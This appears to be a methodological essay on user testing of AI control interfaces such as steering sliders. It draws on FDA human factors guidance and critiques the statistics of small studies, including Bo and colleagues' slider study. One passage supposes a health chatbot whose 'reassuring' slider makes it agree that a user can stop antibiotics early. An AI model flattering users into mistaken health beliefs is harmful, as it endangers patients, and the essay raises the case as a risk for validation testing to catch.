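Makers of medical devices run a different kind of summative test, called human factors validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, wants to know whether users make errors that could seriously hurt someone, not whether the average user does better with one design than another.

Under FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), manufacturers identify the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user does them wrongly or not at all. Participants then perform all these tasks with the final design. FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users and counts lay users and health professionals as separate groups.

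FDA issued a revised edition in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective lists changes to the definitions, the documentation section and an appendix with a report outline. None of these concerns the validation test, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations as unchanged. The minimum of 15 should therefore still apply.

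FDA bases the figure of 15 participants on Faulkner's experiment, in which groups of that size found at least 90% of the known problems and 97% on average. It didn't use a power calculation because, it argues, nobody can calculate a statistically correct sample size when the chance of running into a problem varies between people and is unknown before the test.

FDA also sets no acceptable error rate. The manufacturer has to find the cause of each error or near miss that could lead to serious harm, and fix the design if it can. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion pump's tube while the tube is still connected to the patient. Two others get it right but say the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. In another example, people don't use a disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they know the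 risk. FDA would accept the design, because changing it probably wouldn't change their habit and the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

Some steering interfaces need this kind of test as well. Suppose a health chatbot has a "reassuring" slider that also makes it more likely to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. A person turns it up, asks whether they can stop their antibiotics now that they feel better, and is told yes in a comforting tone. If 2 of 15 participants would act on that answer, the team should find out why they trusted it, change or remove the slider, and test again, even if the group's average prediction score was higher than with plain chat.

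Even if none of 15 people make a certain error, up to about 18% of users could still be prone to it, at 95% confidence. For a rare but dangerous misunderstanding, the team needs to test more people and look for its causes.

Several of FDA's rules would also improve an ordinary summative test:

- Participants don't think aloud, because people don't do that in real use.
- The training matches what real users will get, and some time passes before the test, at least an hour in some cases.
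- The company's own employees don't take part, except in rare cases when they are the only users.
- A manufacturer can't dismiss a serious error by promising better instructions. It has to test the new instructions.

FDA's rules on when to submit test results carry over less well to AI control interfaces. In May 2026, FDA published a companion guidance on this. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the decision now also depends on how long people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and how well existing safeguards work. At a town hall on FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), staff gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, a short summary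 is enough. With a steering slider, changing the model can change what every setting does even if the screen stays the same, so the team needs a new answer key and probably a new test.

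## What goes wrong with small samples of lay users

Many user tests of AI control interfaces have fewer than 20 participants, who often know more about AI than the people the interface is for. Such a test can reveal problems and measure very large effects, but researchers often conclude more from it than the data support. The budget–luxury slider study is a good case to examine because Bo and colleagues report enough detail for others to check the numbers.

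### Fourteen people and four chatbots

Bo and colleagues presented the study in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interface technology. Their 14 participants came from the US and Canada. Seven used language models daily, five weekly and two occasionally. Each person tried four chatbots built on the same model: plain chat, the version with the slider, the version with the calibration step, and a version that learned the steering strength from the tone of the user's messages.

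Participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, then did four tasks, each with a different chatbot. They shopped for gifts (budget or luxury), planned a holiday (touristy or hipster), looked for restaurants (Asian or American food) and chose recipes (for kids or adults). Each task ended when the participant was satisfied or five minutes had passed. The researchers randomized the order, balanced which chatbot went with which task, and didn't tell participants the chatbots' names.

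The researchers then scored how strongly each reply expressed a preference, using the comparison with Yelp reviews, and calculated two sets of correlations.

| | Plain chat | Slider | Calibration | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering strength and replies | | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Stated preference and replies | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Steering on the side the person preferred | | 12 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

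Bo and colleagues cautiously conclude that steered chatbots match people's preferences better than plain chat does. They acknowledge that their sample is small and recommend larger, more realistic studies. They also call plain chat a relatively weak baseline, because it gave people no help with writing prompts, and describe their calibration and learning methods as rough prototypes. These cautions are fair, but some of the problems would remain in a larger study.

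### Counting replies as people

The paper reports p < .001 for the slider's correlation of 0.54. With one data point for each of the 14 people, that correlation would have a p-value of about .05. A p-value below .001 would require at least 34 data points, so the researchers must have counted each reply separately. Slider conversations averaged six turns, which makes about 84 replies.

The learning chatbot's numbers fit the same explanation. Its conversations averaged 5.93 turns, or 83 in total, and the researchers dropped the first two turns of each to give the chatbot time to learn, which left 55 turns. A correlation of 0.26 across 55 independent data points has a p-value of about .06, the paper's figure. Across the 14 conversations, the p-value would be about .37.

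Replies from one conversation aren't independent. They come from the same person doing the same task, usually with a similar setting, and each tends to follow on from the last. A rough formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of replies = replies / (1 + (replies per person − 1) × similarity)

The similarity ranges from 0, if replies from one person are no more alike than replies from different people, to 1, if each person's replies are identical. At a similarity of 0.5, the 84 replies give about as much information as 24 independent ones.

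| Correlation | Reported p | p if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Slider setting and replies (0.54) | < .001 | .05 |
| Learned strength and replies (0.40) | < .001 | .16 |
| Preference and replies, slider (0.46) | < .001 | .10 |
| Preference and replies, calibration (0.59) | < .001 | .03 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because averaging the replies in each conversation would remove some noise and might raise the correlations. But the uncertainty is much larger than the paper suggests. The 95% interval around 0.54 would run from 0.37 to 0.68 if all 84 replies were independent, but with one data point per person it runs from 0.01 to 0.83.

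The comparison with plain chat is weaker still. The paper reports a correlation of 0.46 for the slider and 0.11 for plain chat, but it does not test the difference. With one data point per person, a difference that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

Participants also chose their own settings, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't solve. Someone who likes luxury will move the slider to the right and may also ask for "something special", so the reply can match the slider because of what the person typed. The calibration chatbot's replies matched people's preferences best of all (0.59), although they had almost no relation to the steering strength (0.04). People seem to have got what they wanted by asking for it, as P2 did when the calibration wrongly settled on "budget".

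The researchers could separate the effect of the slider from the effect of what participants typed without recruiting more people. They could take the typed messages, generate the replies again with the slider at 0 and at the opposite setting, and compare them. Because the messages would be the same each time, any consistent difference would come from the steering. Their earlier experiments without users show that steering shifts replies when the questions are fixed, so the slider very likely does something. It is still unclear how much it adds in conversations where people can also type.

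### Choosing the favourite first

None of the steered chatbots differed significantly from plain chat on the seven-point scales for likelihood of use, satisfaction and control. But Bo and colleagues noticed that people often liked one steered chatbot and not the others, so they compared each person's favourite, the one rated highest for likelihood of use, with plain chat. Six people preferred the slider, five the learning chatbot and three the calibration. The favourites scored significantly higher than plain chat for satisfaction (p = .04) and just missed significance for control (p = .05) and likelihood of use (p = .07).

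This comparison favours the steered chatbots even if all four are equally good. If people's ratings differ only because of mood and luck, each chatbot has a one in four chance of getting a person's highest rating, so the best of the three steered ones beats plain chat three times in four. The researchers used a sign test, which counts how many people rated their favourite steered chatbot above plain chat and compares the share with 50%. They should have compared it with about 75%.

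The reported figures are consistent with 9 of 12 people, exactly 75%, rating their favourite higher for likelihood of use, once ties are left out. For satisfaction, they are consistent with 10 of 13. If each person had a 75% chance of favouring the steered chatbot, at least 10 of 13 would do so 58% of the time. The right comparison for satisfaction is between 50% and 75%, because the researchers picked favourites by a different rating. It is probably closer to 75%, because people usually say they would use what satisfied them.

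The paper also states that everyone's highest-rated chatbot was steered. This is hard to reconcile with the 9 of 12 figure, which would mean that three people rated plain chat above their favourite. The researchers may have picked each person's favourite from the steered chatbots only.

The finding about memory is much stronger. All ten people who rated their favourite and plain chat differently expected their favourite to remember their preferences better, and each steered chatbot was also rated higher than plain chat when compared separately. These ratings still only measure what people expected, since nobody came back another day to see what the chatbot remembered.

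The idea behind the analysis is reasonable, because different people may well need different designs. A fair test would let people pick a favourite after one set of tasks, then compare that design with plain chat on new tasks. A favourite that won by luck would usually lose its advantage on the new tasks.

### When a difference isn't significant

It would be just as wrong to conclude that the steered chatbots were no more satisfying than plain chat. With 14 people who each use both designs, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which researchers usually call large.

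A confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. Suppose people rate their satisfaction with two chatbots on a seven-point scale. The average difference is exactly zero, and the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 14 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.9 points, so either chatbot could be almost a point better than the other. To claim that two designs are about equal, a team should first decide what difference is too small to matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that range. If the range is half a point in either direction, the team in this example needs about 37 people.

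Small samples also leave people's preferences uncertain. In the DimSteer study, 11 of 16 participants preferred the sliders to typing instructions overall. Mallavarapu and Gu correctly report that this isn't significant (p = .21). The 95% interval for the share of similar writers who would prefer the sliders runs from about 41% to 89%, so it's unclear whether most of them would. The result would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 16 had preferred the same option. If 69% of such writers do prefer the sliders, a study of 16 has about a 21% chance of finding a significant preference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 55 people.

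Differences between designs are harder to detect when separate groups of people test them. Even with 80 participants, a large sample for this field, *Neural Transparency* could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.63 standard deviations.

Small samples are enough when the effect is very large. All 16 DimSteer participants found the sliders less mentally demanding than typing. Even allowing for chance, this means at least about 79% of similar writers would say the same.

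### Why significant results from small studies are too large

When a small study finds a significant effect, the estimate is usually too high. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) attributes this to the significance threshold. Noisy studies produce estimates scattered widely around the true effect, and only the ones far from zero are significant. If researchers report only those, the average reported effect is larger than the true one.

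Suppose a slider improves satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on 14 people who use both designs. A team's estimate has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, nearly twice the true effect. Fewer than one team in five will get an estimate that large, and those estimates will average about 0.7. Even if every team runs its test properly, anyone who reads only the significant results will think the slider's effect is more than twice its true size.

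Gelman and Carlin call the expected overestimate of an effect the exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect overestimates it by only about 12% on average when the result is significant. The overestimate becomes serious when that chance falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, significant results often have the wrong sign, which is called a Type S (sign) error.

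Their main example had 2,972 participants, which shows that whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect. The original researcher had reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = .015). But other research on birth ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average and would point in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

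The trust result from *Neural Transparency* looks vulnerable to the same problem. The reported difference was 0.46 standard deviations, barely above the roughly 0.44 required for significance with groups of that size. If the chart's true effect on trust is 0.2, the significant estimates from repeated studies of this size would average about 0.55. For planning a follow-up study, Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed effect from evidence outside the original study, such as the wider literature.

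*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations don't help researchers design studies or interpret results, and that it is better to test whether an effect is larger than a chosen minimum. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman himself wouldn't use the method in practice and thinks its value is mainly rhetorical. The critics have a point, since the answer depends on a guess about the true effect. But the disagreement is about whether to calculate the exaggeration ratio for a particular study. Small studies will exaggerate effects either way if only significant results get attention.

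### How twelve became a normal sample

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) reviewed every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Among the 560 user studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 participants, the median was 18, and 70% had fewer than 30.

Caine argues that there is no cut-off between valid and invalid sample sizes, because each extra participant adds some information. She also argues that research on new technology often has to start small. But she warns researchers against choosing a sample size just because others have used it. In-person experiments in which everyone tried every design had 17 participants on average. A study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized difference of 0.5 standard deviations.

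More recent studies seem to be larger. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, extracted statistics from 1,692 quantitative CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 and found a median sample of 40. This isn't directly comparable with Caine's figure because they excluded qualitative research. They also cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental papers used a power calculation to plan the sample, and note that CHI researchers rarely report confidence intervals around effect sizes.

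Small samples would be less of a problem if researchers regularly combined studies. Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016), in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics*, searched the main computing library and found only 56 meta-analyses in the whole field, three of them at CHI. Because meta-analyses are so rare, a study of 14 people tends to remain the only evidence about a design.

### Who the lay users were

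Even a precise result may not apply to lay users if the participants don't resemble them. Few participants in the TalkTuner and DimSteer studies resembled people who rarely use chatbots. The TalkTuner participants were mostly students or researchers. Nine of the 19 had doctorates, and most came from science or technology. Chen and colleagues ask readers to keep this in mind. The DimSteer participants were mostly daily users of AI writing tools, and 11 of the 16 were between 18 and 24.

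The problem extends beyond AI. Linxen (2021) found that 73% of the findings in CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 were based on Western participants, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population.

Recruiting more people in the same proportions doesn't correct a skewed sample. Suppose 70% of daily AI users can predict what a slider will do, but only 40% of everyone else can, and the product's users are split evenly between the two groups. Then 55% of the product's users can predict it. A sample with 13 daily users out of 16, like DimSteer's, will give about 64% on average. A sample of 1,600 in the same proportions would still give about 64%, but its narrow confidence interval would make the estimate look reliable.

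The usual remedy is a quota for each level of experience. A team with 15 places might reserve five for people who use chatbots daily, five for weekly users and five for people who rarely or never do. It should weight the results by how common each group is among the expected users. Quotas stop enthusiasts from dominating the average, but five people are too few to describe a group. If four of the five people who rarely or never use chatbots succeed, the confidence interval for that group's success rate runs from 28% to 99%. Finding out whether beginners do worse than experienced users requires a study designed for that comparison.

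How often people use AI is also only a rough guide to how well they understand it. Someone may use a chatbot every day for recipes without ever thinking about why its replies vary, so asking applicants how they think a chatbot works is still worthwhile.

### Participants who want to please

Study participants often guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the researcher's hopes "demand characteristics". *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured their effect on 450 men in Bangalore, some university students and others auto rickshaw drivers. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 of them the same video on two identical phones and said that one phone used "my new player". She then asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same.

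The videos were identical, but 103 people chose the interviewer's video and 41 chose the other. The remaining 56 said the videos looked the same. The effect was largest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, where 35 chose hers and 7 chose the other. When a local interviewer spoke to students, 24 chose the interviewer's and 14 chose the other, a gap that could be due to chance.

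In a second experiment, the researchers made one of the videos visibly worse. When the interviewer didn't say either phone was hers, only 4 of 50 rickshaw drivers preferred the bad video. When the foreign interviewer said the phone playing the bad video was hers, 27 of 50 preferred it. Students were harder to sway, but the number who preferred the bad video rose from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

Both interviewers said openly which product was theirs, but most researchers are more careful. Bo and colleagues hid the names of their chatbots and encouraged people to be honest, and their participants didn't rate the new designs higher for satisfaction or control. Even so, if one interface is ordinary chat and the other has unfamiliar sliders, most people will guess which one the researchers built. Among the students who chose a side with the local interviewer, 63% picked her video over an identical one,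 so politeness could explain most of the preference for sliders in the DimSteer study, where 69% of participants preferred them.

The large status gap between a foreign researcher and a rickshaw driver may have a parallel in AI research. A lay user who is unsure how chatbots work may be reluctant to criticize a design when talking to someone from a famous university or AI company. Researchers who replace students with true lay users could therefore get a more relevant sample but more polite answers.

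Prediction tests are less affected by participants' wish to please. A participant who wants to help can praise a slider, but politeness won't help them give the right answers. They may still try harder with the design they think is new. To reduce this, the team can present both designs as its own work, give them the same visual polish, and have the sessions run by someone who doesn't know which one the team prefers.

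Running the study online removes the interviewer, but participants can then paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. In a prediction test, those answers would look like those of people who had seen only the slider's label. To detect this, a team can include some questions that only someone who used the slider could answer, such as what changed in the second email they saw, and check the logs to see whether each participant moved the slider.

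### Getting more from a small sample

The cheapest improvement is to ask each person more questions. Suppose people get 70% of yes/no predictions right on average, and their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the group's average then depends on both numbers:

| People | Questions each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 12 points |
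| 14 | 12 | 5.2 points |
| 14 | 50 | 4.3 points |
| 28 | 12 | 3.7 points |

With 14 participants, asking each person 12 questions instead of one makes the result much more precise. Increasing that to 50 questions helps much less, because by then most of the uncertainty comes from which 14 people happened to take part. Asking 28 people 12 questions each gives a more precise result than asking 14 people 50 questions each, and requires less than half as many answers.

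In the study by Bo and colleagues, each participant used each chatbot for only one task. Only three or four people used the slider for gifts, three or four for holidays, and so on, so differences between tasks could easily look like differences between chatbots. For example, most participants preferred recipes for adults, and the model's suggestions already leaned that way, so a chatbot could match people's preferences on that task without any steering. It would have been better to test fewer chatbots and have each person use each one for several tasks.

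When each person produces several data points, a mixed model can account for the fact that those points come from the same person. But 14 people still give a poor estimate of how much people in general vary. A simple check is to average each person's results into one number and see whether the finding still holds. If it appears only when every reply is counted separately, it is a hypothesis that needs further testing.

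Replication helps with most of these problems if the second team keeps the question and changes the sample. The slider runs on an open model, Gemma-2-9b-it, so another team could rebuild the slider. That team might drop the calibration and learning versions and compare the slider with plain chat, using about 50 people with quotas for experience. That would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between each person's two scores. The new result also wouldn't depend on anyone having picked the most promising comparison from the first study. If teams use the same questions and publish their raw data, others can combine their results later.

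### Language models as participants

Some researchers replace human participants with language models, which are cheap and never get tired. In explainability research, the language model reads an explanation of how an AI system works and then predicts the system's answers, as a human participant would. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language models use the explanations when predicting the answers of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's occupation from a short biography.

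In one condition, the simulators saw only the task description and the category names, with no examples or explanations. They still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's answers on several datasets. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the right answer would have scored 50%. To score above 70%, the simulators had to predict at least 40% of the classifier's wrong answers.

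Adding explanations changed little. For one set of occupations, one method described "dentist" with academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the category. Another used obviously relevant words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". The simulators scored 0.712 with both. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

Poché and colleagues then tried the usual fix, which is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1". This stops simulators from answering by common sense, but it created another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation was now one that only named the predicted category, which showed the simulators what each label stood for but taught them nothing about how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend including an explanation like this as a baseline, testing more of the cases that the classifier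 gets wrong, and using several simulators.

A language model simulating a user of a formality slider would probably answer from the label alone and do well even if it learned nothing from the interface. In Poché and colleagues' tests, explanations helped most when the categories were easy to confuse, such as "anger" and "annoyance", so simulators may be more informative about side effects and other less obvious cases. But a person might misread "40" on a luxury slider as a price, which a language model may never do, and finding mistakes like that is a main reason to test people.

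Simulators also don't solve the problem of sample size, because running one model a thousand times is closer to asking one person a thousand times than to asking a thousand people. Three of the four models agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern of small gains from explanations. All four were fairly small open models. Stronger ones might make better use of an explanation, but they would also be better at guessing without it.

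Language models can still help screen questions before the team recruits anyone. If a model that has seen only the slider's label answers a question correctly every time, people probably can too, and the team should find a harder question.
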